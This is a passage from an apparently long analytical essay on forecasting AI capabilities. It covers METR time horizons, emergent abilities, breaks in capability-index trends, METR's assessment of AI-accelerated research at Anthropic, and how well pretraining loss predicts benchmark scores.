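An hour of one kind of work also doesn't equal an hour of another. METR reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, and it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. OpenAI found that the price of a paid software job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success on a set of such jobs. METR also says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, since the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take more labor to fix.

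So the exception covers only claims about task length. We can say that a model has an even chance of completing software tasks about twice as long as its predecessor could manage without assuming anything about how ability relates to hours, but we would need such an assumption to say that the model is twice as capable.

### A steady average of sudden changes

A benchmark's average score can rise steadily even if models master each task suddenly. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the best models go from always failing a task to always passing it within a day. They master one task at the start of each month from January to October. The average score is 10% in January, 20% in February and so on up to 100% in October. With 228 tasks, as in METR's current set, each jump would move the average by less than half a percentage point, too little to notice.

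In May the average stands at 50%. A forecaster can predict 60% for June but can't tell from the average which of the five remaining tasks will come next. Suppose one of the ten tasks is breaking into a bank's computers. Someone who knows only the average should put the chance that models can already do it at one half. If a test shows that they can't yet, the chance that they will in June is one in five. The trend provides a deadline of October, but only if the pace holds and the dangerous task is among the ten, so it provides none for an ability that no one has written a test for.

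### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities arrive this suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. In one arithmetic test, which included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump only at 68 billion. On another test, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, but a much larger model later passed the test without the changes they had proposed.

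Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that if arithmetic could appear like this, so could a dangerous capability, as *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the researchers' choice of metric creates the jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of 30 tokens entirely right with probability p³⁰:

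| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in 30, on average | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Accuracy per token rises gradually from 0.90 to 0.99, while the share of answers that are entirely correct rises from 4% to 74%. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would have seen steady improvement. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models having unpredictable new abilities.

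Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that still scored near chance. But they had also found jumps on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. And they couldn't predict from the falling loss at what size a model would start to succeed. Partial credit can also be misleading. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

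Later experiments found jumps that smoother metrics don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by whether they chose the correct option and by the probability they gave it. Scores still improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This partly supports Pachocki's idea that abilities start at particular losses, although the researchers located the value by testing models that had already passed it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values. On an addition task, the results fell into two groups even with a continuous metric.

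*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines such jumps in ten versions of a small language model at each of five sizes, again with different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different versions, and never came in some of the smallest models. Larger models learned the task earlier on average.

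A change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on at each point, caused the jump. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns into the version of the model from just before the jump, it gained most of the ability at once. In an artificial task with 16 outputs, they also saw the total loss fall in separate drops as the model suddenly learned one output after another. A large language model learns far more than 16 things, which may be why its overall loss looks smooth.

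A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. For safety, though, even the jumps that it does explain can matter. Suppose a break-in takes 30 steps and every one has to work. An attacker whose model gets 27 of them right has not broken in, so the exact success rate is the one that counts, and it really does go from 4% to 74%. An attacker who can retry may not even need 74%. At 4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about nine times in ten. (Repeated runs of one model are rarely that independent.)

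Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does help somewhat with prediction. A safety team that measured a model's accuracy on each step of the break-in could predict the jump if it knew the number of steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a 30-step attack succeeds 40% of the time and a 100-step attack only 5%. But the team can't get the per-step accuracy on this task from pretraining loss or a capability index.

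### What a fixed convention can still do

Defenders of capability metrics can accept most of these criticisms and still point out that models rank similarly on scales built by different groups. Ho and colleagues' scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, even though the scores use no human completion times and the horizons are based almost entirely on them. When Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median yearly rise was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Most of the tests favor similar skills, such as coding and mathematics, which weakens this evidence. The top ten models also scored within about 0.2 units of each other, so their exact order doesn't mean much.

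Values on a scale chosen by convention can still be forecast. The basket of goods behind a consumer price index is a convention, and few households buy exactly that basket, but economists can forecast the index and check whether they were right. Ho and colleagues' fit ignored release dates, so the nearly straight trend is a fact about AI models, given their scale. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

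The choice of scale changes forecasts in ways that people can test. On the published scale, a straight line through GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, puts the best OpenAI model at an ability of 3.70 in January 2028. On the exponential scale, a straight line through the same two models gives the equivalent of only 3.15 on the published scale, which is a year's progress lower. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3.4 and a slope of 3, the first forecast implies a score of 71% and the second a score of 32%. Anyone can compare these with the real score in 2028 without first agreeing on what a unit of ability is.

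Forecasts far beyond the data depend even more on the assumed shape. METR mentions a well-known forecasting model in which changing one parameter, the rate at which horizon growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050. Converting one metric into another carries a similar risk. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150 points, and when the index came out, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are nearly five doublings, which would give Claude Fable 5.2 a horizon of roughly 100 hours, compared with about 3.5 hours for GPT-5. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm that estimate.

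## What does a change in the trend show?

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, capability metrics should start to rise faster, and people can notice this without knowing what any particular score means. Faster progress is part of one feared outcome, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build the next ones even faster. Kaplan writes that developers must not let this happen without human oversight.

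A steeper slope is evidence of AI-driven research only if equal steps on the scale are about equally hard before and after the change, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear exception in METR's time horizons when they estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

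The models before and after the change also have to be comparable. Suppose a company's chart shows only released models up to some date and unreleased ones after it. If models usually exist for three months before release and scores rise by 14 points a year, the later models will appear 3.5 points too high compared with the earlier ones. A line from the last released model to an unreleased one a year later would be 25% too steep.

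Another condition is that nothing else, such as a new training method or a delayed project that finally succeeded, raised scores at about the same time. Most of the disagreement about the recent breaks is about this condition.

AI could still be helping researchers even if the slope stays steady. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for training runs and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Ideas may also get harder to find, so that companies need more and more help just to keep the slope steady.

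### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the record score on its own index began to rise faster in 2024. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration (the exact slopes give 85%). METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in October 2024, by 40%.

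These estimates are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% interval for the new slope ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, and the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra complexity.

The usual explanation for the break is reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's date. The fitting method may account for the gap. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the other.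 Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so the best fit puts the join at an earlier date. Epoch AI's separate lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, before any reasoning model was released.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curve shapes on four metrics by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later models' results. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the metrics: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and a mathematics index. Several curves that steepen continuously also did well, so it isn't clear whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

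The fourth metric showed no acceleration. It used WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three metrics that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it would be if they measured unrelated skills.

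The uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found can't explain why METR's horizons began to grow faster. The best models were in the easy stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, until about when growth sped up, since o1-preview's horizon was roughly 22 minutes. Uneven difficulty should then have slowed growth as models reached the harder stretch.

The 2024 break probably had nothing to do with AI doing research, which makes later breaks weaker evidence that AI is driving research. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI is driving much of a company's research, then learns that the company's slope has doubled. If AI-driven research would cause a doubling 80% of the time and other causes would do so 25% of the time, the probability that AI is driving much of the research rises from 50% to 76%. If other causes would do so half the time, it rises only to 62%. The second case is plausible because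 a new training method nearly doubled the slope in 2024.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, a range based on judgment rather than statistical calculation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

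The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

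METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

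Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, though METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

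The public chart supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size or cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models that METR added to the chart rule this out because their points keep rising too steeply. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, shows that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points well. That slope is still within METR's interval, but it leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI.

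The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. A model can speed up research only once researchers have learned to use it, and the results show up only after the next model has been trained. dprkay guesses that this delay could be three to six months for improvements in pretraining. If the trend changed in October 2025, the AI systems responsible would probably have been in use by that summer. Claude Opus 4.5, which dprkay suggests as a possible starting point, came out in late November, although Anthropic's staff presumably had it earlier. This timing is consistent with METR's view that other factors helped at first and AI became more important later.

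Hiring may be one of those factors. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest. Another researcher favored a different explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

One reason to take METR's conclusion seriously is that its staff, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have read their own expectations into ambiguous data. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

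### One speed-up per company?

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that the writer still updates. In this account, the 2024 break was a speed-up at OpenAI. OpenAI's models overtook the others, so for a while OpenAI's record was also the industry's record. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

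Each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. If AI-driven research had doubled a pace that reasoning models had already doubled, the industry's record should be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, and it doesn't seem to be. nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling, Anthropic's, shouldn't have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

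Epoch AI's published scores support the claim about timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each rate is a crude estimate based on two models, but together they show the speed-up without using AECI or any unreleased models.

The same scores fit the proposed cause less well. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose at only about 9 points a year. OpenAI's trend steepened as soon as it had reasoning models, while Anthropic's took more than half a year longer. nostalgebraist could still be right if Anthropic used reinforcement learning only on a small scale until the autumn.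 The company's records of how much computation it spent on reinforcement learning would show whether it did. METR had access to such data, but they are not public.

A recent result also makes it less certain that the industry's record has sped up only once. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, gives a projected score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. A single model's score could be a fluke, but it could also be the first sign of a second speed-up.

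The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused the break, the slope should level off or fall back, because a company can raise reinforcement learning's share of its training computation from a little to half but can't keep doubling it. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. If AI-driven research caused the break, the slope could keep rising, because each model could be a better researcher than the last.

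### The fall in OpenAI's loss

The sharpest change in trend is in pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the losses OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The fitted loss, which leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that with other ways of fitting the trend, the loss falls roughly four to ten times as fast after the change.

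At the old rate, the loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76, the level at which new mathematics appeared, to 0.70, where Pachocki's forecast range begins. At the new rate, it would take less than five months.

The ratio is so large partly because OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining hasn't reached its limits. But the chart also raises the questions of why OpenAI's progress stalled for so long and whether the fast fall is just the company catching up.

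gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it is. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of computing power kept growing. In about March 2026 the company finished a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Further models followed over the next five or six months as OpenAI used the computing power it had built up. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks this should be the default explanation, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

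A backlog of this kind can produce fast progress even if nobody's research has sped up. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same mechanism under a rule that stops companies from using their new algorithms. The unused improvements would pile up, and a company that later broke the rule could catch up very quickly.

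One detail in OpenAI's figures supports gw. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model from February 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the break. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had reached more than a year earlier.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, offers a partial test of gw's account that a backlog caused OpenAI's break. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so the company had less of a backlog and should show a smaller break if gw is right. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This difference fits gw's account. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that something else happened too, although the two companies used different test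 texts and their losses aren't directly comparable.

More basically, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Code from a single company could also resemble some models' training data more than others', which would lower those models' loss without making them better at predicting text in general.

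Another possible artifact is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o in 2024. This can't explain a fall that began in 2026, but it could have made the earlier slope look too flat. The newer tokenizer generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Even if the change hid an improvement of 0.05, which is a generous allowance, the true slope before the break was about 0.037 a year, and the loss still fell about four times as fast after the break, rather than seven times.

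### Why the indices did not break with the loss

The sevenfold speed-up in the loss's improvement did not show up in capability indices, at least at first, though we would expect it to if better prediction makes models more capable. From February to June 2026, every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index was within two points of the straight-line trend that began in 2024. Most of those models came from OpenAI, so the mismatch isn't fully explained by the loss figures covering one company while the index covers all of them. METR's capability index also has no break at that time.

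Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a December 5 research note, which Techkoll summarizes. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a long series of output tokens. A model working on a hard problem may write thousands of tokens before it answers. How much these tokens help depends on whether the model breaks the problem into useful steps and notices its own mistakes. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these skills. Because the indices let models use their output flexibly, both better prediction and more effective use of long outputs raise a model's score.

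OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities to different degrees over time. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining began to contribute more again in 2026.

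An index could keep rising at the same rate even if the sources of its growth change. Suppose that in 2025 better prediction adds 2 points to the index and better use of output adds 12, while in 2026 prediction adds 9 and use of output adds 5. The index rises by 14 points in both years, although the contribution from prediction has more than quadrupled.

The explanation's weak point is that it requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That would be a strange coincidence unless the two are connected, for example because OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining. The note presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The benefits of better pretraining may also take some months to reach the index, because developers need time to adapt their post-training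 to a new base model. Claude Fable 5.2's high score in November may reflect such a delay, though the model comes from a different company.

If the note is right, a break in a single metric's trend is poor evidence about research as a whole. The loss can start to fall faster because a company has shifted its efforts, and an index can stay on a straight line while one part of the research behind it accelerates.

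### Data that would separate the explanations

AI-driven research, reinforcement learning and a backlog all predict a steeper slope for a while, so a few more points on the same charts won't distinguish them quickly. Other measurements could:

| Measurement | If AI is speeding up research | If the cause was a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's slope over the next year or two | Keeps getting steeper | Levels off or falls back |
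| Training computation needed to reach a given loss | Falls faster each year | Falls suddenly once, or at the old rate |
| Anthropic's computation for reinforcement learning, month by month | Need not change around the break | Rises sharply shortly before it |
| Scores on tasks that companies don't train for | Probably rise faster too | Stay close to the old trend |

The second row is the most useful for the dispute about OpenAI. A lower loss may only mean that the company spent more on a training run, but if it needs less computation to reach the same loss, its methods have improved. OpenAI could test gw's account further by publishing when its researchers found the improvements that went into Spud. If they found most of them in 2024, AI contributed little to those discoveries.

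OpenAI could test for an artifact by measuring the same 13 models again on a larger and more varied text and reporting the loss per byte, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer. Epoch AI or METR could test the explanation in METR's December note by limiting every model to the same number of output tokens and recalculating its own index. If the note is right, the recalculated index should follow the loss more closely, and its trend should break in early 2026.

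A company could also measure AI's contribution without using a slope. It could randomly assign some research projects to teams limited to last year's models and compare how long similar projects take with and without this limit. This would miss some effects, such as ideas that spread between teams, but it would avoid the problems of units and one-off causes.

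## Can a score predict which tasks a model will manage?

Even if researchers agreed on why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026, they still wouldn't know what the next model can do. People who call AI progress predictable may mean that someone can forecast the next value of a metric, such as a loss of 0.73, or a score on an existing benchmark, such as 60% on a set of programming problems. They may also mean that someone can forecast an ability for which no test exists yet. Safety teams most need warning of these untested abilities, but nearly all the evidence is about metrics and benchmarks.

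### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast both a loss and a benchmark score before it had finished training GPT-4, and described the methods in its technical report of 2023. For the loss, it trained much smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their results:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c

C is the amount of training computation. The number c is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The curve came very close to GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase.

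The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and looked at their pass rates, the share of attempts that solved a problem. It assumed that

−(average logarithm of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

In an invented example, the left side is 3.0 for a model with a thousandth of the full model's computation and 2.1 for one with a hundredth, so it shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase. It should then be about 1.47 with a tenth of the computation and 1.03 with all of it. The corresponding pass rates (strictly, their geometric means) rise from 5% to 12%, 23% and finally 36%.

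This forecast also did well, though only for groups of problems. OpenAI noted that a larger model sometimes does worse on an individual problem. The method also needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of their success rate, and zero has no logarithm. On one test, about whether a bet had been wise given what the bettor knew, models did worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

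Forecasting the loss of a planned training run is much easier than forecasting an industry's or one company's loss years ahead, because the company already knows how much computation and which method it will use. Someone who extended OpenAI's 2022–2025 trend in February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November. At the faster rate that Cotra and Denain fitted to the data, it fell by about 0.12. That error of 0.10 is over 40% of the drop from GPT-3.5 to the first model with groundbreaking mathematics.

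Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models of increasing size, so in 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational scaling laws", which use models that other people have already released. They reduced the models' scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying abilities, much as the capability index reduces them to one. They related these abilities to training computation within each family of models, then used them to predict performance on other tasks. They reported that simple benchmarks could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Measuring several abilities is an improvement on a single number because a model can be strong in one and weak in another. But the researchers still needed weaker models' results on the agent tasks to fit the relation.

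### From loss to task scores

Other researchers tried to predict task scores from pretraining loss in place of computation. This made the predictions steadier. If two models differ in size or in the amount of training text but reach the same loss, they tend to do about equally well on tasks. In the best cases, the relation has a simple form:

task score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common these best cases are by re-examining 46 tasks from a well-known 2024 study. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a curve of this kind closely. Among the other 28, some scores fell as the loss improved, some rose and then fell, and some were very noisy or showed no trend. On other tasks, models made no progress for a long time and then improved sharply, which is the pattern behind the dispute over sudden abilities.

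The text used to measure loss mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score when loss was measured on web pages. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed far better at the task for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching the text reversed which group looked better.

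This should worry anyone who infers a model's abilities from OpenAI's published curve, because the curve shows loss on code. A change in the training data could improve that loss while doing little to improve the model's performance in biology, for example.

A relation found by one research group can also fail to appear in another's results. Two studies shared ten tasks, and their trends differed on three. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

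The 39% figure comes from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it may not apply to the leading models. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods could make such predictions reliable, just as they did for training neural networks.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss does correspond to ability if the pretraining data stay the same, even when the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. But developers keep changing their data, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same amount of computation on different data can perform differently. A company can therefore learn a lot from the loss when it compares its own training runs on one fixed dataset, but an outsider comparing models from different years or companies can learn much less.

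Researchers have also split the prediction into two steps, first predicting how much probability a model will give to the correct answers on a task, then converting this into a success rate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that related methods need a fixed set of possible answers, so they can't easily handle a task such as writing a program. It adds that nobody had tested the earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Those tasks are much closer to the abilities that safety teams worry about than the common-sense tests that most of this research relies on.

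The average loss is a poor guide to a particular ability because very few tokens may depend on that ability. Suppose one token in every thousand of the test text depends on a difficult deduction. A new model learns to make such deductions, and the probability it gives the correct token in those places rises from 1% to 60%. The loss on these tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.51, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.004, a fifteenth of the drop from 0.76 to 0.70. A better grasp of how programmers name their variables could lower the average just as much.

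### Equal losses, different scores

Everything so far concerns models fresh from pretraining. Post-training loosens the relation further, and the clearest figures on this come from Kaplan's December article. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
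|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude losses can't be compared with the OpenAI ones, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Within each company, though, models with nearly the same loss differ by as much as 10 or 22 points. The scores don't depend on Anthropic's version of the index, either. Epoch AI's own version puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

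GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for ranking models by loss, because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length. Compared with GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model either, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 10 points higher. So loss can still be informative when comparing models with similar post-training.

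Anthropic's newest models show how easily this can mislead. 凤凰网 gives both numbers for seven of them from 2026, three of which Anthropic has not released:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
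| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line fits these seven points well. The score rises by about 5.6 points for every 0.01 drop in loss, and no model is more than 3 points off the line. But the table alone overstates how well loss predicts ability. At a loss of 0.279, the line predicts a score of about 155, while the three Sonnets scored 130 to 140.5. That error of 15 to 25 points equals one to two years of progress at the index's recent pace. The line fits the 2026 models partly because Anthropic was improving post-training and pretraining in the same months, so the newer models benefited from both.

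### How much does loss leave out?

Kaplan's examples show that scores can rise while the loss stays the same, but a few chosen pairs of models can't show how much this usually matters. Ivanov estimated this by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download. The pretrained versions of these models are public, so Ivanov could measure each model's loss on the same text and adjust for the different tokenizers.

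Ivanov took every reasoning model that had both a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a public base model, except one that was too big for the available machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The regression assumed that

expected index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The number c is the yearly rise in the score among models with the same loss, and it came out at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% in the study's title, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a model released a year later with the same loss could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long.

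Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.90), so the formula's typical error is about a third of the scores' standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 8 points, for example, the typical error would be about 2.5 points, or a little over two months of progress for the best open models. That is quite accurate, but it measures how well the formula fits the models used to derive it, and forecasts for new models would probably be worse. The formula also predicts the overall index score, so it can't identify which tasks a model will manage.

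The release date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from the loss. Better post-training is presumably the largest part. Models may also have started to write more before answering, and companies may have trained more heavily on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks. The regression can't separate these factors. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so with only 19 models it is hard to separate the effect of date from that of loss, which is one reason the interval is wide.

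Ivanov measured losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This is reassuring after the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found, and it weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is misleading because newer models have seen more code. But losses on single datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI's test text comes from a single codebase.

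The gains at equal loss in Kaplan's figures are much faster than 6.9 points a year. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose 10.5 points in eight months, a rate of about 16 a year. From GPT-4o to o3 the rate was about 24 a year. But both comparisons include the switch to reasoning models, which lifted scores once, while all of Ivanov's 19 models were already reasoning models. If another new training method brings a jump of that size, 52% will turn out to be too low. (What gains at equal loss mean for a limit on loss is a matter for a later section.)

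### One model, many levels of ability

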